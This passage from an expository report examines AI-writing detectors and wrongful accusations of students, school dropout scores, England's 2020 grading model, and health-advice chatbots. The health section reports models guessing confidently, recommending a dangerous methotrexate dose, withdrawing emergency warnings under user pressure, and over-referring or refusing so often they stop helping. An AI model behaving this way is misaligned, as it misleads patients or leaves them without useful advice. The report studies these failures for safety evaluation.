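The asterisk is less clear. Turnitin shows it instead of a number because false positives are more common at low percentages, which is a sound reason. But an essay with no suspect sentences gets "0%", so an instructor who sees an asterisk knows that the software found something. An instructor who already distrusts the student may take it as a mild accusation. The cut-off is also abrupt. In an essay of 50 sentences, nine labelled sentences produce an asterisk, and ten produce "20%" with highlights.

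Turnitin gives no signal when other limits apply. It says in its FAQ that false positives can occur in text that repeats itself, varies little in structure or paraphrases without developing new ideas, and advises instructors to take this into account. Instructors have to remember this advice themselves, although software could measure repetition and display a warning on the essay concerned.

An AI detector gives no warning when an unfamiliar model wrote the essay. Turnitin's list of the models it can detect in English ends with models released in March 2026. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that how often the detector Pangram missed AI rewrites of abstracts depended strongly on which version of a model had produced them. Pangram missed between 27% and 45% of AI rewrites, depending on the field. A score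 of 0% is therefore weak evidence that a student did not use AI.

### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays. On the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate was 61%, and all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays as AI-generated, according to Liang's later account in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

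Those 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, probably because writers with a small vocabulary choose more predictable words. The researchers tested this by having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, which made false positives much rarer. Simplifying the American essays made false positives more common. The pattern may not hold in other languages, since *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers.

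Newer tests of commercial detectors give very different results. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence that it wrongly flagged international applicants or people who had taken an English test more often than others. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The results from before ChatGPT suggest that most of this gap reflects greater use of AI by international applicants.

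That result is reassuring for essays of 250 to 500 words by strong applicants, but it may not hold for first-year students with weaker English. Isley and colleagues also counted only essays that GPTZero labelled as AI with high confidence, so a university that acts on low-confidence labels would get more false positives.

The choice of detector matters even more. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% for one detector, Binoculars, to 100% for another. Editing by a native speaker raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study shows that some detectors are unusable, but because it included no manuscripts by native speakers, it can't show whether they are biased against non-native speakers. One of its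 authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

Autistic writers have reported similar problems. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared posts from autism forums with other posts on Reddit. An AI detector flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the others. The detector was a 2019 program built to recognise GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about detectors in use now.

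Chambers and Kelley also report Turnitin's finding that its detector had a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only on texts under 300 words. If this is correct, the minimum length also protects second-language students. But this finding comes from the company's own test, and the independent results for GPTZero and Pangram do not show how well Turnitin works.

### How many accused students are innocent

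Turnitin aims to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents, and says that before each update it checks this rate on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT. The share of accused students who are innocent also depends on how many students use AI. Turnitin (2026) reports that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 were scored as more than 80% AI-written, compared with 3% when the detector launched in 2023. These figures come from the detector, so they are only a rough guide to how many students use AI.

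Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 150 of them by AI. If the detector finds 80% of these (an assumed rate) and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the expected numbers are

correct flags = 150 × 0.80 = 120

false flags = 850 × 0.01 = 8.5

share of flagged students who are innocent = 8.5 / (120 + 8.5) ≈ 7%.

The next table shows the results when one or both of the inputs change. The third row uses the rate at which Pangram flagged human-written abstracts in the turnover study, one in 5,000. The last row uses the average false positive rate on the TOEFL essays.

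| Essays written by AI | False positive rate | Flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 7% |
| 3% | 1% | 29% |
| 15% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 61% | 81% |

Before it buys a detector, a university can set the highest false positive rate it will accept, then check how much AI text each detector still finds at that limit. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes this method for institutions. At a limit of 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector in the study that remained accurate.

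Even a rate of 1% adds up over a degree. A student who submits 40 essays has a

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student's style changes little between essays. Fewer students then get a false flag, but those who do may get several, and a panel could mistake these for repeated cheating.

About a quarter of all misconduct referrals at Australian Catholic University in 2024 were dismissed, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). About 90% of the cases involved AI, and the university dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025. The dismissal rate is not the software's error rate, because a panel may dismiss a case for lack of proof and staff can refer students for other reasons. But some students waited six months for a decision, with their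 results withheld.

### Accusations that reached a court or an ombudsman

In November 2024 Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay that a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI. According to Oelze's report, he said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance of AI writing.

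The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze, the professor, then emailed Newby that he had expected the office to make its own decision. The office had instead adopted Oelze's finding. The same officer rejected Newby's appeal.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled the finding on 28 January and ordered the university to expunge it from Newby's record. The judge held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation. She also found that the university had denied Newby an adviser, ignored the results from the other detectors and prevented a real appeal by sending the appeal to the officer who had decided the case. She did not rule on who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin is accurate. According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued that Oelze also relied on the essay's content and his own experience, and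 that Turnitin is "reliable, accurate and an important tool".

The two scores of 0% did not prove Newby's innocence, because detectors miss a lot of AI text. But like disagreement among the models in an ensemble, they were a reason not to rely on any of the scores. The university could have asked Newby for drafts and had him explain the essay to someone other than his accuser.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for universities in England and Wales, found similar faults in cases it summarised in *AI and academic misconduct*. One autistic student got a zero despite having supplied notes and plans. The software had already flagged another of the student's essays, which the university had accepted the student wrote. The OIA upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the evidence or given enough reasons. The university then reconsidered the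 case and found no misconduct.

In another case, an international student told examiners about looking up synonyms on Google, and the panel treated this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, says a substantial body of research shows this. Research on older and free detectors does show it, but Isley and colleagues' results for GPTZero point the other way. The university should still have considered this, because the answer depends on the product and the length of the text.

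Some accusations are correct. A third student admitted using AI in a dissertation without declaring it, and the OIA rejected the complaint.

Banning detectors would not stop accusations, because people also guess who used AI. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge essays, half of which were probably written by AI. The staff's judgments had an AUROC of 70%, and of the essays they suspected, GPTZero classified about a third as not AI-generated. Staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for essay quality. A good detector could protect some of these applicants if a low score counts in their favour and a high score only starts an inquiry.

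### Dropout scores that don't show which help to offer

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to give schools a risk score for that pupil. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department said the predictions could lead to "critical interventions", but gave schools no instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record how schools responded. Without such records, if graduation rose among flagged pupils, the department could not tell which help, if any, had caused the rise.

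A dropout score estimates how likely a pupil is to drop out, but a head teacher with 20 tutoring places needs to know which pupils tutoring would keep in school. In an invented example, one group of pupils has a 60% risk because they work long hours to support their families, and tutoring lowers it to 58%. Another group has a 30% risk because they are failing algebra, and tutoring lowers it to 15%. Even a perfectly accurate score would rank the first group higher, although giving that group all 20 places would prevent 0.4 dropouts on average and giving them to the second would prevent 3.

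Even an accurate score does not apply to the choice of help, just as the mole sorter did not apply to the question about growth. The practical rule is to use the score to decide which pupils to talk to, and to choose the help after finding out why each one is struggling. To predict which help works, the state would need to record what help each pupil received. If places are scarce, it could also assign some of them at random among similar pupils and compare the results.

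An accurate score can also produce very unequal false alarms. Suppose each of 100 pupils at one school has a 30% risk of dropping out, each of 100 at another has a 10% risk, and the system flags anyone above 25%. It flags everyone at the first school, including the 70 who will graduate. It flags nobody at the second and misses the 10 who will drop out. The second school loses out if the flag brings extra help, but the 70 pupils at the first school lose out if it lowers teachers' expectations.

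The best argument for these systems is that some have helped. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that they can reduce chronic absence and course failure. As with COMPOSER, such a test can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of everything introduced with it. The paper adds that machine learning can find patterns school leaders miss, and that small districts with too little data can borrow it from others. A district that does so should check that the resulting model works for its own pupils. If it can't check this, a simple rule, such as a warning when a pupil's average mark falls below a set level, at least makes the reason for the warning obvious.

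### England's exemption for small classes in 2020

The British government cancelled England's school exams in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then standardised the grades. For a large class, it calculated how many of each grade to award, mainly from the school's earlier results in that subject, and assigned them in the order of the teacher's ranking.

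In its *Letter to heads of centre*, the exams regulator Ofqual argued that the model would make grades consistent between schools and with earlier years, and said it had chosen the model after extensive tests of different approaches. Some such correction was reasonable, because unadjusted grades reward students for having a generous teacher rather than a strict one.

A school's past results don't reliably predict the grades of a very small class. Suppose each student at a school has a 20% chance of an A. A class of five will get one A on average, but it has a 33% chance of getting none and a 26% chance of getting two or more. The standard deviation of the share of As is 18 percentage points for a class of five and 7 for a class of 30. Ofqual therefore gave teachers' grades more weight in smaller classes, on a sliding scale, and left them unchanged in the smallest.

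The problem was that teachers tended to grade more generously than the model. The following example uses invented weights and assumes that every school usually awards As to 20% of students and every teacher predicts them for 40%.

| Class size | As in a usual year | As the teacher predicts | Weight on the teacher's grades | As awarded | Share of students with an A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 40% |
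| 10 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 3 | 30% |
| 30 | 6 | 12 | 0% | 6 | 20% |

In three classes with equally good students and teachers, a student in the smallest class is twice as likely to get an A as one in the largest. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their students were more likely to benefit.

Withholding the model's output was right for the small classes, but the exam boards needed a fallback that was no more generous than the model. They could have measured nationally how far teachers' grades exceeded past results and lowered small-class grades by the average difference. In the example, this would have left one A in the class of five. It would have been unfair to some students, because in about a quarter of such classes two or more students would have earned an A.

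Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* says standardisation "did not command public confidence". Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) says the authorities decided on 17 August to award teachers' grades. Students kept the model's grade if it was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). In the example, the class of 30 now gets 12 As, the same share as the class of five. But an equally able class whose strict teacher predicted only six As still gets six, which is the unfairness the model was meant to correct.

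## Getting language models to say when their health advice does not apply

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. When a model can't safely answer a question as it stands, it can decline, ask for a missing fact, or answer and state the answer's limits. In tests where facts were missing, leading models of mid-2026 usually chose "not enough information" when it was a listed option, but in free-form replies they mostly gave advice without first asking for those facts.

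### Why the earlier methods do not carry over directly

The mole sorter accepts only photographs, so its developers can measure its errors on moles and treat everything else as unfamiliar. A language model accepts any question, and a hospital can't measure how much a new question differs from the model's training text, because that text is too large and varied for anyone to list and companies usually keep it secret.

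Facts that users leave out are a harder problem. Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever. What should I do?" Fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*). The question is ordinary, so no measure of unfamiliarity would flag it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts missing facts, which leave no trace in the text, with ambiguous wording, where a reader can see the competing meanings. The parent may not realise that age matters, and the model can answer as if the baby were a year old without saying so.

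### Declining, asking and stating a limit

The best reply to this parent is to ask the baby's age. Since the parent may not write back, the model should also state a limit, such as "If your baby is under three months old, go to hospital now." The model should decline to answer when nothing the user could type would make the answer reliable. For example, if the parent asks whether a heart murmur is harmless, the model should decline and explain that somebody has to listen to the heart.

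*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, a set of tests covering six reasons a question may have no answer as asked. The examples and responses in this table are invented.

| Reason | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary fact is missing | "Is this dose safe for my son?" | Ask his weight and age |
| The request has several meanings | "Can I stop my tablets?" from someone who takes three kinds | Ask which tablets |
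| The premise is false | "Which antibiotic will cure my cold?" | Explain that antibiotics don't work on colds |
| Nobody knows | "When will my next relapse be?" | Decline and explain why |
| The answer depends on personal values | "Should I have the operation or live with the pain?" | Set out the considerations |
| The answer has changed since training | "Which vaccine is recommended this winter?" | Search, or state the date of the information |

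AbstentionBench includes answerable questions, so a model can't score well by always refusing. But it sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a good score doesn't show that a model chooses the right response. *EARS* (2026) summarises the benchmark's 2025 results, in which even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

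### Training and scoring that reward guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

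Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will produce models that guess.

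Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. This is Chow's rule with the threshold written into the instructions.

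Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing clear. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out unstated context. Better scoring might therefore stop a model from inventing a drug's dose but not get it to ask how old the baby is.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that deducts points for wrong answers about facts but not for refusals. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a live ranking of current models, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on this test, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they seldom give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%, but it is a very small model that can have memorised relatively few facts, so it probably declines to answer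 many questions. A low hallucination rate alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a model.

### Checking whether guidelines cover the question

A developer can make the problem easier by having the model answer only from a fixed collection of guidelines. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software retrieves relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. Unlike the training text, the collection can be listed, so software can check whether it covers a question.

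The women's health system by Shankar and colleagues makes this check before the model writes anything. GPT-4o wrote questions from guidelines on pregnancy and gynaecology, and the researchers selected 100,000 representative ones. An existing program converts each question into 1,024 numbers that reflect its meaning. A small network reduces these to 256 numbers and then to one, called the energy. The system answers if the energy is low, and abstains or passes the question to a person if it is high.

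The network learns from covered questions and from two kinds of outside question. The easy kind comes from public collections of general-knowledge questions and medical exam questions. To make the hard kind, a language model rewrote covered questions for another specialty, for example by changing "uterus" to "prostate". A simplified form of the energy penalty is

penalty = ln(1 + e^(E_covered − E_outside + m)),

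where m is the margin by which the outside question's energy should be higher. With a margin of 1, a covered question at 0 and an outside question at 3 give a penalty of 0.13. If the two energies were the other way round, the penalty would be 4.02. Training adjusts the network to make such penalties small, and a second part of the formula moves questions with similar meanings closer together.

The researchers compared the energy score with an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples and with a nearest-neighbour score.

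| Method | AUROC, easy outside questions | AUROC, hard outside questions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | above 98% | 96.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | above 98% | 95.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | above 99.8% | 85.5% |

The nearest-neighbour score takes little compute and would be enough to reject a question about mortgages. On hard questions, the energy score looks only slightly better than the classifier, but the difference matters more at a strict threshold. When the threshold was set to detect 95% of outside questions, the false positive rate was 23.5% for the energy score and 33.1% for the classifier. The paper labels outside questions as the positive class, so it appears that a system using the energy score at this threshold would refuse nearly a quarter of the questions it could answer. A less strict threshold brought the average of the two error rates down to 7.3%.

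The network needed both easy and hard training examples. When it trained only on easy ones, its AUROC on a mixture of easy and hard questions fell from 97.0% to 78.7%. This supports the objection by Li and colleagues that a trained detector works only on cases that resemble its examples. It also casts some doubt on the hard test, because the researchers made its questions by the same rewriting method as the training questions. They mention a more realistic danger, that someone who isn't pregnant gets advice on diabetes in pregnancy. They have not yet connected the check to a complete question-answering system or tried it with clinicians.

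The energy score also reflects only the question's topic. A question about a baby moving less in the womb would pass because the guidelines cover it. But in the rules that Jagga and colleagues describe, reduced movement is an emergency only in the second and third trimesters, so the right answer depends on how far along the pregnancy is, which the woman may not have mentioned.

### Agreement across repeated answers

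Software can also ask a model the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy across the groups. This semantic entropy is high if the answers split between "go to hospital" and "wait until morning", and the system can then withhold its answer. The method resembles measuring disagreement within an ensemble, except that one model supplies all the answers.

Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which semantic entropy identified unreliable answers about women's health better than perplexity did. Semantic entropy is slow and takes a lot of computing power because the model has to write every answer several times, so they suggest using the energy score first and semantic entropy for borderline questions. But repetition won't reveal an assumption that all the answers share. For example, if all ten answers are based on the feverish baby being a year old, they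 will agree.

### An instruction to name missing facts

The easiest method is to tell the model to say when its advice does not apply, using the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*. They propose that hospitals review AI failures as surgeons review deaths and complications, without assigning blame, and they work through five illustrative cases. In each case, the system prompt told the model to flag patient groups for which evidence is limited, to decline to advise outside its competence, and to name any missing information and explain how it would change the recommendation.

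In one case, a doctor asks Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, about a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The patient's old records list 10 mg of methotrexate but not how often she takes it. The patient asks for a refill of 10 mg daily, as printed on her pill bottle. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, so a daily dose is seven times too much and can be fatal. The model recommended refilling the prescription at 10 mg daily, with routine monitoring and blood tests in six weeks.

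The review classifies each failure in four steps.

| Step | Finding in the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records, and a daily dose on the bottle |
| Mechanism | The model deferred to a wrong source and did not recognise a well-known hazard |
| Effect on care | An inappropriate recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on how often methotrexate is taken, verification of the patient's medicines, and a pharmacist's review |

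The instruction to decline did not help, because refilling a common arthritis drug is an ordinary task. The instruction to name missing information did apply, since the records gave no dosing frequency, but the model used a plausible one from the bottle. The main remedy is a fixed rule, like the age and laboratory checks described earlier, which works whether or not the model detects the problem.

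Five selected failures can't show how often such instructions work. The two people who classified the cases agreed on all 20 judgments, but both helped write the framework, so other reviewers might agree less.

### Tests with missing facts

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed key facts from 100 multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." Claude Opus 4.8 chose this option 80 times, GPT-5.5 83 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 85 times. In the remaining cases, the models gave confident wrong answers. Newer models have since replaced all three.

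In a more natural test, Hua and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a patient's messages so far and had each model write a free reply. GPT-5.5 then classified the replies as asking for information, advising self-care, recommending a doctor, or recommending urgent care. When the right action was to ask for information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. An instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%.

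One example is the question "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 advised sitting down, then gave a long list of symptoms that would require an ambulance and some common causes. The content was reasonable, but its questions came only at the end, where a dizzy person might never reach them. Stating the limits of health advice is of little use if the reader doesn't see them.

The contrast between the two tests suggests that models respond strongly to being offered the option to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found directly that, in most of the older models they tested, adding this option generally increased uncertainty and abstention far more than removing facts from the question did, although it did not always make GPT-4.1 more uncertain. Uncertainty may have risen partly because an extra option spreads the probability more widely. Larger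 models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

*PSEBench* (2026) gave models a way to request missing facts in 1,362 reports of patient-safety events. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models produced about one question per case, roughly what the task needed, while three models specialised for medicine produced almost none. A developer might therefore do better to have a general model choose whether to answer, request more facts or decline before it writes to the user, though these studies did not test whether that helps real patients.

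### Counting missed emergencies and needless referrals

A model can avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital, so a fair test has to count unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of OpenAI's health service that launched in January 2026. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), and recommended seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 responses to cases suitable for home care (64.8%).

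The 64 emergency responses came from only four descriptions, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. According to the medical magazine Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continuously updates the model.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same four descriptions through six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all since superseded. The share of responses to emergencies scored as not urgent enough was 17% with the original exam-style prompt, 50% when the models replied freely to a patient-style message, and 21% when they had to answer that message with a single letter. Every free reply scored as not urgent enough still advised same-day care.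 For the diabetic patient without test results, these replies typically advised checking glucose and ketones and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check. This is a well-stated limit because it covers a patient who can't get the missing results. The differences between formats make the 51.6% a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, although the replication did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

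Missing facts also explain many needless referrals. ChatGPT Health over-referred 95.3% of cases suited to home care when given only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when also given measurements such as laboratory results. Sending someone with a sore throat to a doctor may be sensible if nobody has tested for a bacterial infection.

Two other studies report both errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on breathing problems. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) tested a purpose-built assistant on simulated patients. The studies used different cases and definitions, so the table is not a ranking.

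| Model | Urgent or high-risk cases rated too low | Cases rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 (superseded) | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (superseded) | 16% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 (superseded) | 22% | 7.3% |
| Personal Health Assistant | 6.9% | 11.0% |

The assistant's developers had decided in advance on limits of 5% for urgent cases rated too low and 30% for cases rated too high. The assistant exceeded the first limit but stayed well under the second, so it could have referred more people without breaking that limit.

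A model also has to maintain a correct warning for the rest of the conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma models with simulated users. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but withdrew their advice when the user played the symptom down with a remark like "it's basically stopped", which added no clinical information.

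### When caution leaves people without useful advice

Models may also decline, ask or refer so often that they stop being useful. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases. In the test by Hua and colleagues, the short safety instruction reduced GPT-5.5's failures to recommend needed care from 23.3% to 5.5% of cases, but raised unnecessary recommendations from 43.1% to 56.9%. The measure of unnecessary recommendations is strict because it counts any referral made before the patient had given enough information, even if a cautious doctor might have done the same.

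Hua and colleagues also tested a Gemini Pro model that made the opposite error. With the instruction, it rarely recommended unnecessary care (14.6%) but failed to recommend needed care in 63.7% of cases. It did worse once patients had supplied all the facts, which suggests that it kept asking questions when it should have sent them to a doctor. A limit on reply length may also have cut off some of its recommendations.

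Asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve a model's advice. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark, MediQ, in which telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses less accurate. In *PSEBench*, Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now outdated model, asked four or more questions in most cases but rarely identified the missing fact. Unneeded refusals can also leave people without help, since people ask chatbots about their symptoms more often in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

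Software can sometimes look up the missing fact instead of asking. Noora Health, a charity that advises families in India over WhatsApp, stores details such as a pregnant woman's due date. Its system uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, to extract symptoms from each message, and a separate program then applies rules written by clinicians, much as in COMPOSER-LLM. Jagga and colleagues tested the system on 427 real messages and found that it detected 81.0% of emergencies, up from 56.5% with the previous system. A language model given the same rules directly detected 83.7%, so the gain came from the written rules.

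The new system has since assessed 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 as emergencies, with a reported false alarm rate of 17.8%. The published scores imply that about 38% of its flags in the test were false. Busy nurses may leave false alarms uncorrected, which could explain part of the difference. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses' labels contain mistakes.

Noora's clinicians wrote rules only for the emergencies its programme covers, and the software has just two outputs, "emergency" and "non-emergency". A message about a symptom that no rule covers therefore gets the same label as a harmless one. With a third output, "no rule covers this message", the nurse would know to judge the message without the software's help.

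## Telling the decision-maker that the guidance does not apply

A signal is useful only if the person making the decision notices it, understands it and acts on it. Suppose the mole sorter detects that a photograph probably doesn't show a mole. Its designers still have to decide whether to hide the result "malignant, 95%" or show it with a caution, and whether to explain the problem. They also have to decide whether to interrupt the nurse or leave a note in the record, and whether to give the signal before or after she forms her own view.

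Experiments mostly support hiding doubtful outputs and telling the decision-maker what is unusual about the case. However, hiding an output can itself cause errors, such as missed treatments.

### Withholding the output or showing it with a caution

The main reason to hide an output is that people struggle to disregard an answer they have seen. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI output lowered professionals' performance on a dermatology task from 51% to 44%, and non-experts' performance on an art task from 51% to 34%. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice, most of it wrong, also suspended judgment less often. Paying them for accuracy made them somewhat more willing to suspend judgment, but did not significantly weaken the AI's effect.

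The main reason to show the output is that it may be right. A dermatologist can compare it with her own opinion, and a nurse working alone at night may have no other guidance.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested what to tell people when an AI defers a decision to them. The researchers took photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti on which the AI was too uncertain to decide, and asked 198 people online whether each one showed an animal. Each photograph came with a note that the AI had deferred, its prediction, both or neither. Accuracy was highest with the note alone, at 61.9%, compared with 58.4% with neither. The researchers suspect that the note made people concentrate harder. Overall, accuracy was 57.8% when people saw the prediction and 60.2% when they didn't.

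Without the note, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People tended to struggle with the same photographs as the software, so they often needed no help when it was right and were easily misled when it was wrong. If the software is right on a share q of the doubtful cases, showing its prediction changes accuracy by an average of

5.1q − 8.7(1 − q) percentage points,

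which is above zero only if q is more than about 63%. The software was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred, so hiding its predictions was sensible. A hospital whose check withholds many outputs that are right 90% of the time might do better to show them with a caution. Bondi and colleagues themselves expect the results to differ for other tasks and for experts.

A caution can also lower people's confidence without improving their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that planners were less confident in their decisions when a forecast displayed its uncertainty. But their confidence was not significantly related to their performance, so their lower confidence doesn't show that they used the forecast more wisely.

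### When people read silence as "all clear"

The best evidence about clinicians comes from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the study of acute respiratory failure mentioned earlier. Its 259 participants, from nine US states, read descriptions of real patients. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them, and each disease has its own treatment.

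Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or the software would have withheld it.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
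|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without AI. The researchers note that in this condition, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

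One explanation is that clinicians took "the model defers to you" to mean that the AI had not found the disease, even though each had ticked a box beforehand confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Another is that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention. A doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may settle on pneumonia.

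The order of the cases could also have contributed. Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so some clinicians may have missed more later because they were tired. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have tested this.

When the software withheld predictions, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 points among the others. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was not designed to compare such groups.

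The wildlife experiment found no similar harm, perhaps because participants had only one question to answer about each photograph. When a tool gives several answers, a designer could put "not assessed" beside each missing one and ask the doctor to record a decision about it. The tool could also withhold all its answers when one is doubtful, though the doctor would then lose some good advice. The study tested neither remedy. Nurses who use the San Diego sepsis alert get even less information, since it doesn't display indeterminate results.

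### How abstention affects the advice that follows

Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues reported an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each decision, they chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice. Every decision had two good options, and nobody learned whether their answers were right.

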